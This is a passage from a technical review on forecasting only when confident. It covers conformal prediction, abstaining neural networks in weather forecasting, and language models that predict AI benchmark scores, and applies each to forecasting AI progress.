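A record of 128 months covers almost eleven years. The bound of 1/7, about 0.14, is better than the 0.25 guaranteed by always saying one half, but it still allows a typical error of 38 percentage points. Halving the bound to 1/14 would take 16,384 months, or 1,365 years. Drucker's own version of the strategy guarantees an error below a chosen size with a chosen probability. For an error of less than 10 percentage points with 90% probability, it may need a sequence of up to 2^4000 observations.

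The strategy also ignores trends. If a benchmark score rose steadily from 0 to 100% over the 128 months, predicting that the next block will resemble the last would have an expected squared error of about 0.048, or a typical miss of about 22 percentage points. A straight line through the first few scores would predict the rest perfectly. The strategy gives up a lot of accuracy on easy sequences like this one to protect against every possible sequence.

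The bigger difficulty for this topic is that the forecaster picks the window at random, regardless of confidence. The strategy might require predicting a single month in the middle of a crisis, or the next 64 months at once. Qiao and Valiant also find that letting the forecaster choose based on the numbers so far improves the worst case by no more than a constant factor. So the theorem shows that choosing when to predict can be valuable, but not that a forecaster should predict when confident. Models trained to abstain rely on a different assumption, that past data show which periods are predictable.

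Drucker's other main result comes closer to a confidence rule. A frog wants to cross a road and needs one minute without a car. It knows only that the share of minutes with a car keeps coming back down to, say, 10%. Drucker's strategy gets the frog across safely with a probability as close to 90% as desired, and makes the frog more willing to cross when it has seen fewer cars. The strategy has to include some randomness, because a car could always arrive in the minute a fixed rule would choose.

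No strategy can guarantee the frog more than a 90% chance of crossing safely, which is also its chance if cars arrive independently in 10% of minutes. Someone who waits for a good month to predict "no serious AI incident" is in a similar position. Choosing the month carefully can protect against unlucky patterns, but without better signals it can't guarantee a higher success rate than the base rate implies.

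### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

The opponent in the game can be hostile but has to fix the numbers without knowing when the forecast will come or what it will be. Qiao and Valiant describe this as a world indifferent to the predictions, but AI developers and governments react to forecasts. A laboratory that reads a forecast of a security breach may tighten its controls, and a forecast of rapid progress may attract investment that speeds progress up.

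The guarantee fails completely if the world can react to the forecast. An opponent who reads the forecast first can make every coming month 0 if it is one half or more, and 1 if it is less. Every forecast then has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the forecaster can do no better than saying one half.

Even helpful reactions to a forecast can spoil a forecaster's record. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI agents will escape a test environment next quarter, and the laboratory fixes the weakness in time, the forecast gets a poor Brier score even though it may have prevented the escape. After several such warnings, the forecaster will look overconfident. Raising the confidence threshold in response would exclude some of the most useful warnings. Confident warnings probably also provoke stronger reactions than hesitant ones. If so, the distortion would mainly affect the forecasts that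 pass the threshold.

A forecaster could seal the forecasts until the outcomes are known. This gives a cleaner test of accuracy, but no one is warned in time to act. The forecaster could also publish a conditional forecast, such as an 80% chance of an escape if the laboratory leaves its controls unchanged. That forecast can't be scored if the laboratory then changes its controls.

### Adjusting the interval instead of the timing

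A forecaster who has to answer every quarter can still decide how wide to make the prediction interval. One common method, conformal prediction, bases the width on past errors. Suppose a forecaster has predicted the top score on a benchmark 99 times, and the 90th smallest error was 6 points. The next interval is the new prediction plus or minus 6 points. If the 99 past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval therefore has a 90% chance of containing the outcome.

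AI scores are unlikely to be exchangeable, because recent systems differ from old ones and the pace of progress can change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop this assumption and correct the width after each outcome instead. Their rule is

*a*(*t* + 1) = *a*(*t*) + *g* × (target miss rate − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the last interval and 0 if it fell inside. The forecaster uses *a* as the miss rate when setting the next interval, so a smaller *a* means a wider interval. The step size *g* determines how strongly the forecaster reacts.

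With a target miss rate of 10% and *g* = 0.05, one miss lowers *a* from 0.10 to 0.055. Each hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits undo one miss. Three misses in a row take *a* from 0.10 to −0.035. Whenever *a* is negative, the interval includes every possible value, which amounts to abstaining. It takes seven hits to bring *a* back to zero, so a quarterly forecaster would in effect abstain for almost two years.

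Gibbs and Candès prove that, with these settings, the miss rate over *T* forecasts can't differ from the target by more than 19/*T*, even if the data change arbitrarily. After 190 forecasts, the interval hit rate must be at least 80%. But 190 quarterly forecasts would take more than 47 years. After twelve, the bound is 19/12, which is more than 1, so it doesn't limit the miss rate.

The guarantee also covers only the average, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* calls it weaker than the usual conformal guarantee. The 2025 paper contrasts it with methods that need the data to stay close to exchangeable. A forecaster can reach a 90% hit rate over 100 forecasts with ten misses spread evenly, or with ten misses in the first months after AI progress suddenly speeds up. The second record is much worse for anyone who relied on the forecasts in those months. A long calm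 period beforehand can make the speed-up more damaging, because twenty hits in a row raise *a* from 0.10 to 0.20 and narrow the intervals. It would then take five misses in a row, not three, before the interval included everything.

A larger *g* makes the intervals react faster to a break, but it also makes them swing between too narrow and too wide in ordinary times. Gibbs and Candès had thousands of outcomes in their experiments and used a *g* of only 0.005. They predicted the daily volatility of stock prices and checked the hit rate over moving windows of 500 trading days. They reported four stocks, chosen from twelve because a fixed method clearly failed on them, and the hit rate of the adaptive intervals stayed near 90% for all four. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for which the fixed intervals failed during the 2008 financial crisis. A 500-day window covers about two years,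 so it can hide a few bad weeks at the start of a crisis.

In a second test, Gibbs and Candès predicted the 2020 presidential vote in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. The fixed method's hit rate fell sharply when the results moved from one time zone to the next, while the adaptive method's stayed close to 90%. Both tests involve real, visible changes, and they are good evidence that the adaptive method recovers from a sudden change when outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers.

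The results also depended on the error measure. Dividing each stock's error by its predicted volatility kept the errors fairly stable over time. Without that step, the adaptive method's hit rate swung much more widely. Forecasters of AI abilities that grow exponentially would similarly want percentage errors, because a forecast that is always 10% off misses by a growing absolute amount.

The method needs the outcome of each forecast before it can set the next interval. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem. Because AI incidents are reported with a delay, a forecaster could keep narrowing the intervals after a miss they don't yet know about.

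### Publishing only the narrow intervals

A forecaster who combines the two ideas by calculating an interval every time but publishing only the narrow, informative ones may not achieve the promised hit rate. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) explains why. An interval that includes every possible outcome can never miss, so all the misses are among the others. If a forecaster makes 100 intervals with a 90% hit rate and 40 of them include everything, the ten misses all fall on the remaining 60. Publishing only those 60 gives a miss rate of about 17%.

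With the adaptive rule, withholding intervals could drastically lower the hit rate of those published. In the example of three misses followed by seven all-inclusive intervals, the hit rate over the ten quarters is 70%, but it falls to 0% for the published intervals if the forecaster withholds the seven.

The problem also occurs in real data. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery analysis in which the promised miss rate was 1%, but more than 30% of the confident "active" labels were wrong. In the paper's own tests on 41,127 compounds screened against HIV, ordinary conformal prediction missed more often than promised for the compounds with the lowest predicted activity and less often for those with the highest. The pattern reversed with a different measure of error. Selection can therefore make the hit rate better or worse, and a forecaster can't assume which.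 The same failure can occur when all the intervals have the same width, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates.

Jin and Ren correct for selection by comparing each selected case only with past cases that the same rule would have selected. Suppose that only 19 of the 99 past benchmark forecasts had intervals narrow enough to publish. The forecaster ignores the other 80 and sets the new interval using the 18th smallest of those 19 errors. The new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than that 18th error. If past errors in such cases were unusually large, the published interval becomes wider. In Jin and Ren's drug tests, the resulting miss rates stayed close to the target or below it.

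In *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024) limit the expected share of misses among published intervals. Solomon and colleagues explain that one of Gazin and colleagues' procedures lowers the permitted miss rate in proportion to the share of cases selected. If a forecaster publishes 20 intervals out of 100 and wants at most 10% of those to miss, each must have a permitted miss rate of only 2%. This can make the intervals needlessly wide when few cases qualify. Solomon and colleagues' alternative decides whether to publish a prediction and how much to include in it at the same time. In their tests on predicted categories, it gave more informative results while still controlling misses.

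All three methods assume that past cases are comparable with the new one, which a change in the pace of AI would undermine. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) removes that assumption when the outcomes are categories. Its hit rates hold separately for each size of prediction set, even when an opponent chooses the outcomes. The forecaster would still need many outcomes for each size before the hit rates were informative.

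Jin and Ren's approach also needs at least nine comparable past cases for a 90% interval, because with eight, the largest past error has only an eight in nine chance of being at least as large as the new one. With fewer than nine, the method returns an interval that includes every possible value. A quarterly forecaster who is confident half the time would need four and a half years to collect nine cases, and would have to assume that the pace of AI didn't change in the meantime.

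## Weather and time-series models that decline to forecast

Meteorologists have tested the idea of forecasting only in predictable periods more directly than researchers in most other fields. Tiny differences in the state of the atmosphere grow quickly, so forecasts for more than about two weeks ahead are usually poor. But some conditions make the weather more predictable. During El Niño, for example, unusually warm water in the tropical Pacific affects temperature and rainfall around the world. Meteorologists call a forecast that uses such conditions a forecast of opportunity.

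Computer scientists have since developed similar methods for many other kinds of time series. This work tests the policy of forecasting only when confident, but none of it concerns AI progress, so applying it to AI is an inference.

### Keeping only the most confident forecasts

Mayer and Barnes (2021), in *Subseasonal Forecasts of Opportunity Identified by an Explainable Neural Network*, trained a neural network to predict whether a standard measure of air circulation over a point in the North Atlantic would be above or below normal 22 days ahead. The network's input was a map of heat radiation leaving the tropics, which shows where the storms are. It gave each of the two outcomes a probability, such as 88% for one and 12% for the other. Mayer and Barnes ranked the forecasts by the probability of the predicted outcome and found that accuracy rose as they discarded more of the least confident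 ones. They also traced which parts of the maps had led to correct forecasts. These parts formed a pattern resembling the Madden-Julian Oscillation, in which stormy and dry areas move from the Indian Ocean to the central Pacific over 20 to 90 days.

*Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks* (Barnes, Toms and colleagues, 2020), by an overlapping team, measured how much accuracy improves. The team used global sea-surface temperatures to predict whether Seattle would be warmer or colder than normal three months later. They trained a small network on 1950–2005 data and tested it on 168 monthly forecasts from 2006–2019.

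| Forecasts kept | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 168 | 62% |
| Most confident half | 84 | 63% |
| Most confident tenth | About 17 | 82% |

Almost all of the improvement in accuracy came from the most confident tenth of forecasts. The figures imply that the rest of the more confident half were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than the less confident half, at 61%. A forecaster who kept only the more confident half would have made half as many forecasts and gained one percentage point of accuracy.

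The 82% is uncertain because it represents about 14 correct forecasts out of 17. If every forecast had the same 62% chance of being right, 17 independent forecasts would include at least 14 correct ones about 6% of the time. The evidence is probably weaker than this calculation implies, because one El Niño can last many months and make several neighbouring forecasts right or wrong together. But the confident forecasts had a plausible physical cause. When Barnes and colleagues averaged the maps behind 63 confident and correct forecasts, the El Niño region stood out.

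Keeping the most certain share of forecasts is different from keeping those above a fixed confidence threshold. *Deep Learning Meets Teleconnections* (2025), a study of European winter weather, defines a forecast of opportunity as one with a certainty above the 90th percentile. This rule keeps a tenth of the forecasts even if all of them are uncertain, whereas an 80% confidence threshold might keep none. A forecaster working in real time can't rank today's forecast against future ones, so the cut-off has to come from past forecasts.

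### Learning to say "I don't know"

If researchers apply a threshold only after training, some of the training has already gone toward fitting cases that nobody could predict. In her blog post *IDK*, Elizabeth Barnes says her exams gave her the idea for an alternative. She let students write "I don't know" and hand in a solution within 24 hours for half credit, and then wondered why she made her neural networks answer everything.

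Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, give the network this option during training. The network divides its probability among ten possible answers and an eleventh option, abstaining. Training minimizes a penalty called the loss:

loss = −log(*p*(right) + *p*(abstain)) − α log(1 − *p*(abstain)).

The first part penalizes probability on wrong answers, and the second penalizes abstaining. Suppose α is 1 and the network moves 60% of the probability on each of the ten answers to abstaining.

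| Training case | Probability on the right answer at first | Loss at first | Loss after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Hard | 10% | 2.30 | 1.36 |

Abstaining raises the loss on easy cases and lowers it on hard ones, so the network learns to abstain on hard cases. It also learns less from the cases on which it abstains, which gives more influence to those on which it is confident. After training, when it no longer has the right answers, it abstains on cases that resemble the ones that were hard in training.

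The weight α determines how often the network abstains. Barnes and Barnes adjust it during training with a controller that raises α when the network abstains more often than intended and lowers it when the network abstains less often. The controller checks the rate over 192 cases at a time because, with the usual batches of 32, a target of 90% abstention would leave only about three forecasts per batch, and the rate would fluctuate too much.

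The researchers tested the method on artificial climate data, so they knew which cases were predictable. In one test, 29% of the maps contained a strong El Niño and kept their correct answers, while half of the rest received a random wrong answer. In another, two of the ten categories had only wrong answers, and in a third, 5% of all answers were wrong at random. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same data and applied a confidence threshold afterwards. They trained 50 networks for each set-up and tested each on 5,000 cases.

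Accuracy rose as coverage fell for both kinds of network. Those that learned to abstain were more accurate at most levels of coverage, by up to 4.5 percentage points. That figure compares the best networks of each kind at the most favourable setting, so users should expect a smaller gain. In the El Niño test, both kinds identified about the same share of the predictable cases, and the improvement came from predicting those cases better. A threshold alone can't provide this advantage, because it only removes forecasts and leaves the rest unchanged.

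*Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for regression problems* (Barnes and Barnes, 2021) extends abstention to predicting a quantity. The network gives a best guess and a standard deviation, and abstains when the standard deviation is too large. During training, a case whose standard deviation is twice a reference value counts a quarter as much as a case at that value.

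In this version, the network can also learn its own abstention rate. When 29% of the artificial cases were predictable, it made forecasts for about 24%. When 30% of the maps had corrupted areas, it correctly made forecasts for the other 70%. But Barnes and Barnes had to choose the penalty for abstaining, which was 0.1 in the first test and 0.05 in the second. With real data, nobody knows what share of cases is predictable, so it would be hard to tell whether the penalty was right.

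### Abstaining on part of a forecast

A government office may want to know the top score on a benchmark for each of the next four quarters, while the forecaster is confident about only two. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time series Forecasting* (Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues, 2026) studies three rules for such cases. With full abstention, the forecaster publishes the whole sequence or nothing. With partial abstention, the forecast starts with the first period but can stop early. With interval abstention, it can cover any unbroken stretch of periods.

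All three rules use the model's estimate of its squared error in each period. Full abstention adds up these estimates and publishes the forecast if the total is below a limit. The other two rules subtract a fixed credit for each period forecast and choose the stretch with the lowest resulting total. A larger credit increases coverage. The table uses invented errors, a limit of 16 for the whole sequence and a credit of 4 per quarter.

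| Expected squared error in quarters 1–4 | Full abstention | Partial abstention | Interval abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | Publishes 1–4 | Publishes 1–3 | Publishes 1–3 |
| 1, 2, 5, 9 | Publishes nothing | Publishes 1–2 | Publishes 1–2 |
| 6, 2, 3, 9 | Publishes nothing | Publishes 1–3 | Publishes 2–3 |

In the last row, partial abstention can include the two better quarters only if it also includes the poor first one. Similarly, if an AI laboratory will release a much stronger system sometime in the next six months, the top score may be harder to predict for the coming quarter than for the one after.

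Stradiotti and colleagues tested the rules on 24 public datasets, each with 380 to 38,400 time series, forecasting 6 to 50 steps ahead and aiming for coverage of 70% to 95%. Their version of full abstention beat three other methods on 22 of the 24 datasets. On average, it reduced selective error by 14% compared with two methods that reject the forecasts with the widest prediction intervals, and by 19% compared with a method that repeatedly switches off random parts of the network and measures how much its predictions vary.

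Partial abstention reduced the error by another 7%, and interval abstention by 2% more. Interval abstention adds little because uncertainty usually grows with time, so the best stretch to forecast normally starts at the beginning. For most forecasts of AI capabilities, stopping early would probably capture most of the benefit too.

### Predicting which forecasts will fail

A forecasting model may estimate its own errors poorly, so Inácio and colleagues train a second model to predict how large those errors will be, an approach called metalearning. The second model uses only features of the recent data, such as trend, seasonality and irregularity, and can reject a case before the first model makes a forecast. It predicts where the error will rank among all the errors on the same series. Because a rank has no units, the second model can apply what it learned on one kind of series to another.

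The data are monthly and quarterly series from M1, M3 and Tourism, three collections used in forecasting research. Two neural networks forecast the next six months or four quarters. The second model, which rejects forecasts, was trained on one collection, adjusted to the earlier part of another, and tested on the later part. The table gives the results for one of the networks with a cut-off meant to reject 40% of its forecasts. The error is relative to the size of the values, and the oracle rejects the forecasts that turned out worst.

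| Collection | All forecasts | Second model | Variability of recent errors | Interval width | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism, monthly | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.325 | 0.172 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 0.272 | 0.180 | 0.236 | 0.259 | 0.144 |
| M1, quarterly | 0.143 | 0.042 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.033 |

The second model reduced the error by 25%, 34% and 71%. Interval width, perhaps the most obvious sign of uncertainty, did much worse. On the monthly tourism data, rejecting the forecasts with the widest intervals increased the error by 13% compared with keeping every forecast.

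The rejection rule based on the variability of recent errors needs no second model and still helped on all three collections. Someone who forecasts AI but has too little data to train a second model could use a similar rule, such as declining to forecast when their recent errors have varied widely.

### When the climate or the data change

Inácio and colleagues also tested their second model on a new collection of series without adjusting it. This is related to testing a changed regime, although here the set of series changes, not the period. On familiar collections, the correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of errors was between 0.71 and 0.90. When the model was moved from monthly M3 to monthly M1 data, the correlation was 0.63 with one forecasting network and 0.57 with the other. The model still beat most of the simpler rules.

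Adjusting it with 30% of the forecasts from the new collection improved the ranking every time, but even for the smallest collection, that was more than 500 forecasts with known outcomes. Someone forecasting AI who needed that many after each change of pace would not finish collecting them before the next change.

The relationship between some signs of confidence and accuracy reversed in the new data. On monthly M1 data, forecasts with wider intervals tended to have somewhat larger errors, with a correlation of 0.21. On the monthly tourism data the correlation was −0.27, so forecasts with narrower intervals, which looked more certain, tended to have larger errors.

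The cut-off can also fail. Xie and Alsinglawi tested two abstention scores, including one of their own that flags a forecast when variables that normally move together stop doing so. When they set the cut-off in advance, it rejected every forecast in 6 of 168 combinations of dataset, model, score and target coverage. In others it seems to have accepted every forecast, since the error on accepted forecasts was identical to the error on all forecasts, even when the target coverage was 50%.

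Between these extremes, abstaining sometimes increased the error. In one case with a 70% coverage target, abstaining reduced the error by 8.8% when Xie and Alsinglawi set the cut-off on the test data, but increased it by 21% when they set it beforehand.

*Assessing decadal variability of subseasonal forecasts of opportunity using explainable AI* finds, in climate simulations, that predictability during forecasts of opportunity varies from decade to decade. A forecaster who measured the accuracy of confident forecasts in a more predictable decade would therefore overestimate their accuracy in a less predictable one. Mayer's doctoral dissertation, *Application of neural networks to subseasonal to seasonal predictability*, finds that confident forecasts can reveal differences in predictability under future climates that may not appear in an average over all forecasts. This suggests checking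 confident forecasts separately for changes in predictability.

The Seattle study tested its network on later years than those used for training, so it covered some change in the climate. But Barnes and colleagues removed the straight-line trend from the data to allow for global warming, and they still recommend constantly re-examining and recalibrating such models as the climate enters less familiar states. None of these studies tests a fixed abstention rule on a single series that suddenly changes pace, which is the main worry with AI.

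### How AI forecasting differs

These methods learn from many repeated cases, but AI has only one history. The Seattle network had 672 months of training data, the artificial climate tests had at least 8,000 training cases, and the smallest of the 24 datasets had 380 series. The most promising way to adapt metalearning to AI seems to be to treat each benchmark as a separate series and learn from old benchmarks which score curves are hard to extrapolate. But the benchmarks would cover the same few years and test the same AI systems, so a few hundred of them would contain much less information than a few hundred unrelated series.

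The weather forecasters also learned the outcomes after only 22 days or three months. Even so, the Seattle test took 14 years to produce 17 highly confident forecasts. AI benchmark results can arrive as quickly as weather data, but forecasts for several years ahead can't be checked until those years have passed, and incident reports may arrive late.

Another difference is that AI benchmarks change, whereas a temperature in Seattle means the same thing in 2019 as in 1950. People correct benchmarks and replace them with harder ones when models reach the maximum score. Each replacement breaks the series and leaves fewer past forecasting errors to learn from. The weather researchers also removed the long-term trend and predicted only whether temperatures would be above or below normal. In AI, people usually want to know the trend, and a rule that recognizes predictable departures from a trend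 may not help predict whether the trend will continue.

Finally, new cases have to be comparable with old ones. Stradiotti and colleagues assume that the series in each dataset are exchangeable, and they enforce this by randomly splitting the data into 60% for training, 20% for setting the cut-off and 20% for testing. Doing the same with AI would mean training on a random selection of benchmarks and testing on others from the same years. If progress had sped up during those years, the training data would already include the speed-up, which a real forecaster would not have seen. Their method handles ambiguous cases, and they leave unfamiliar ones to future work.

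El Niño returns every few years, so a record going back to 1950 contains many examples. AI may also have recurring patterns that a forecaster could learn from, such as the jump in scores when a laboratory releases a much larger system. But a new training method that speeds up progress may have no close precedent.

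## Language models that predict benchmark scores and state their confidence

Work on predicting benchmark scores probably provides the most direct test of a confidence threshold on forecasts of AI capabilities. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict, from only a written description of a benchmark, how well GPT-4 or GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, would score on it. The forecasting models also stated their confidence, so the researchers could apply a threshold.

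### Predicting a score from a description

Park and colleagues' dataset, EVALCAST, has 2,290 records, each pairing a score from a research paper with a description of the test. Another language model wrote the descriptions from the original papers, leaving out the benchmark's name and all results. The researchers checked 60 descriptions. One revealed the benchmark's identity, none revealed the score, and some omitted details that might have helped a forecaster.

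One example uses word puzzles from a radio show. Callers solve the on-air puzzles in seconds, while listeners get a week for the harder ones. The forecasting model predicted from the descriptions alone that GPT-4o would solve 68% of the on-air puzzles and 14% of the weekly ones. GPT-4o solved 65% and 6%, so the average error was 5.5 percentage points.

Most predictions were much further off. The table gives the average error in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

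| Forecaster | 2023–2024 (767 records) | 2025 (1,523 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the average score | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Using the scores of benchmarks with similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, a smaller language model | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

The first row uses the average of the scores it is predicting, an advantage no real forecaster would have. GPT-5's error was still 31% lower in the earlier period and 36% lower in the later one. In a small comparison, seven PhD students predicted 20 scores each and missed by 19.6 points on average. But an error of almost 15 points is too large for many purposes, since the actual score could easily be 45% or 75% when the prediction is 60%.

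Park and colleagues also examined the 100 largest errors on accuracy scores. In about a third of them, the prediction was too close to the score for random guessing. In another third, the model underestimated how mistakes add up over a multi-step task. A forecaster could recognize some of these tasks from the description and abstain. It is unclear whether abstaining would help, because the analysis didn't cover how often the same features appear in tasks the model predicted well.

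### Raising the threshold

After each prediction, the model reviewed its reasoning and chose one of ten phrases for its confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Park and colleagues treated the phrases as ten bands of probability. Using only the records that report accuracy, they raised the confidence threshold one band at a time and plotted the error and coverage of the remaining predictions.

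For both GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, the error tended to fall as the confidence threshold rose, so their confidence was informative about their accuracy. But the error fell less steeply on the 2025 records than on those from 2023–2024. Park and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen more examples like the older records in training. A model that has partly memorized a published result can be confident and accurate without any skill at forecasting, so the 2025 curve is the better guide to real forecasts.

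GPT-5's average error was almost the same in both periods, so someone who looked only at that average would not have noticed that its confidence had become less informative.

The confidence phrases can rank predictions, but nobody can check whether they are calibrated, because the instructions ask for a predicted score and a confidence level without defining what counts as correct. If the model predicts 62, calls this "likely" and the score turns out to be 66, nobody can tell whether the forecast was correct. The missing definition also makes it impossible to set a confidence threshold based on how harmful a wrong forecast would be, as Chow's rule does. Asking for the probability that the score will fall within 10 points of the prediction would solve both problems.

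### Twenty-three confident forecasts

Park and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on new results. Between 5 and 23 September 2025, they collected 79 records from 52 newly released papers, and GPT-5 made its predictions before outside search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5 could search the web, but the researchers excluded any prediction for which it found the paper that reported the result. GPT-5's average error was 14.1 points, compared with 25.5 for always predicting the average score.

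GPT-5 was more than 50% confident in 23 of the 79 predictions (29% coverage). Those 23 had an average error of 9.3 points, compared with 14.1 points across all 79, which implies an average of 16.1 points for the other 56.

| Predictions | Number | Share | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79 | 100% | 14.1 |
| More than 50% confident | 23 | 29% | 9.3 |
| All others | 56 | 71% | 16.1 |

The threshold lowered the error by about a third but removed 71% of the predictions. An 80% threshold could only have removed more.

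Luck alone probably doesn't explain why the 23 confident predictions had smaller errors. If the 79 errors had a standard deviation of 14 points, about the same as their average, 23 predictions drawn at random would have an average error of 9.3 points or less about 3% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because several records come from the same paper and their errors may be correlated. There is also no baseline for the confident predictions alone. They may have been about benchmarks with typical scores, where guessing the average score would also have been accurate.

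The 56 less confident predictions were still useful, because GPT-5 was probably more accurate on them than guessing the average score would have been. Guessing the average could have matched GPT-5 on those 56 only if it had missed the other 23 scores by about 48 points each, which would require nearly all of those 23 to be close to 0 or 100. A researcher deciding which benchmark to build would therefore do better with all 79 predictions, each labelled with its confidence, than with only the 23 confident ones.

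The test also provides little evidence about forecasting only in confident periods. GPT-5 made all its predictions within 19 days, so its confidence could only separate predictable benchmarks from unpredictable ones. The abilities of GPT-4 and GPT-4o were already fixed, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 the month before, so a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress that September would not have changed the correct answers.

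Park and colleagues predicted how an existing model would do on a new benchmark, whereas most people who forecast AI capabilities want to know how a future model will do on an existing one. Their task was easier in one important way, because researchers had already published many scores for GPT-4 and none exist for an unreleased model. Park and colleagues say they haven't verified that their results extend to substantially different models.

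*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method closer to forecasting a new model's scores. A language model estimates a missing benchmark score from the new model's known scores on other benchmarks and the scores of five similar models. One version hides the names of the models and benchmarks, which makes it harder for the language model to answer from memory. A forecaster could use this method only after a new model's first scores were out.

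### How far to trust stated confidence

A prediction interval is easier to check than a phrase expressing confidence, because the outcome either falls inside it or doesn't. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 language models 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. Most questions weren't about AI, so this is only an indirect test of how well models forecast AI progress.

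The models could search an archive of news articles and had to give 90% intervals. The intervals from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the correct value 79.1% of the time, so it missed about twice as often as it should have. GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2, the worst, reached 61.5%. Qin and Andriushchenko also tested three of the models at target levels of 80% and 95%. All three fell short at every level, and the shortfall grew with the target. This is a problem for a selective forecaster, who relies on the highest levels of confidence.

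All the models gave wider intervals when their central estimates were further off, though some did so much more consistently than others. This pattern may partly result from Qin and Andriushchenko dividing both the width and the error by the actual value. Suppose a model's central estimate is 100 and its interval runs from 80 to 120. If the answer is 100, the width is 40% of the answer and the error is zero. If the answer is 50, the same interval has a width of 80% of the answer and the error is 100%.

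The models didn't widen their intervals enough on hard questions. When the answer was between 1 and 10, most models had a hit rate above 80%, but when it was above 100,000, most were below 65%. The hit rate also fell from about 86% when a model searched once to 65% when it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think models search more on harder questions. If so, a forecaster could publish only the answers that took one search, which would bring the hit rate close to the intended 90%. The number of searches is known before the outcome and doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested it as an abstention rule.

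On yes-or-no questions, language models can make the opposite mistake. According to the *AIA Forecaster* report, they hedge towards 50% and may give a 60% chance to an event whose true probability is 85%. With an 80% threshold, such a model would make no forecast for that event, even though its true probability is above the threshold.

The AIA Forecaster corrects for this by pushing probabilities away from 50%. If past results showed that a model's odds should be squared, a forecast of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, would become 90%, or 9 to 1. This correction keeps the forecasts in the same order of confidence, but more of them would pass a fixed threshold. A forecaster should therefore correct the probabilities before choosing the threshold.

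Some recent models are fairly well calibrated without any correction. In the prediction-market test by Yang and colleagues, the average gap between GPT-5's probabilities and the observed frequencies was about 4 percentage points, compared with 7 for market prices. OpenAI's o3 was the best-calibrated model tested. It was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%, the forecasts a high threshold would keep. However, 76% of the events were about sports, where similar events occur every week.

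A confidence signal that works on one kind of question may not work on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tests whether small models can judge their own answers to quiz questions. When one model abstained on the 20% of answers that did worst in a self-check, its error rate on the rest was 27.1% for a set of school science questions, compared with 36.9% when answers were ranked by the average probability of their words. On questions designed around common misconceptions, the error rate was 39.5% with the self-check and 37.5% with a simple ranking by total probability.

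### Answering when the crowd is unsure

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tried an earlier kind of selection that didn't use the model's confidence. Their GPT-4-based system searched the news and answered 914 yes-or-no questions from forecasting platforms, making up to five forecasts per question at different dates. On a separate set of older questions, the system had done best relative to the human crowd under three conditions: the crowd's probability was between 30% and 70%, the question had opened fairly recently, and the search had found at least five relevant articles.

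| Forecasts included | Share of forecasts | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| All three conditions | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 |

The system beat the crowd on the selected questions, but its own error rose by a third, almost to 0.25, the error from always forecasting 50%. The conditions selected questions on which the crowd's forecasts were not very informative. A confidence threshold would probably have selected very different ones. When the crowd was very sure of an outcome, the system tended to do worse than the crowd because it rarely gave low probabilities.

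The system's advantage also shrank on the newer test questions. When the crowd was unsure, the system scored 0.199 on the older questions and the crowd scored 0.246, a lead of 0.047. On the test questions, that lead fell to 0.002. When all three conditions were met, the lead was 0.007, slightly more than 1.5 standard errors. Halawi and colleagues say their standard errors are probably too small because the forecasts aren't independent.

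In every setting, averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's gave a better Brier score than either alone. On the full set, the average scored 0.146. Similarly, the AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, did slightly worse than market prices, but combining its forecasts with those prices did better than the prices alone. Someone with an uncertain forecast can therefore give it a low weight in an average instead of withholding it.

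### AI forecasters in 2026

AI forecasters have improved a lot since Halawi and colleagues' test. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that the results fit parity better than superiority. The one-sided p-value for the AI system Cassi was 0.41, so the data gave no good reason to think its accuracy differed from the superforecasters', though this doesn't prove they are equal. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeats the company's objection that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

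On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. The newspaper added that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and that the tournament covers only four months.

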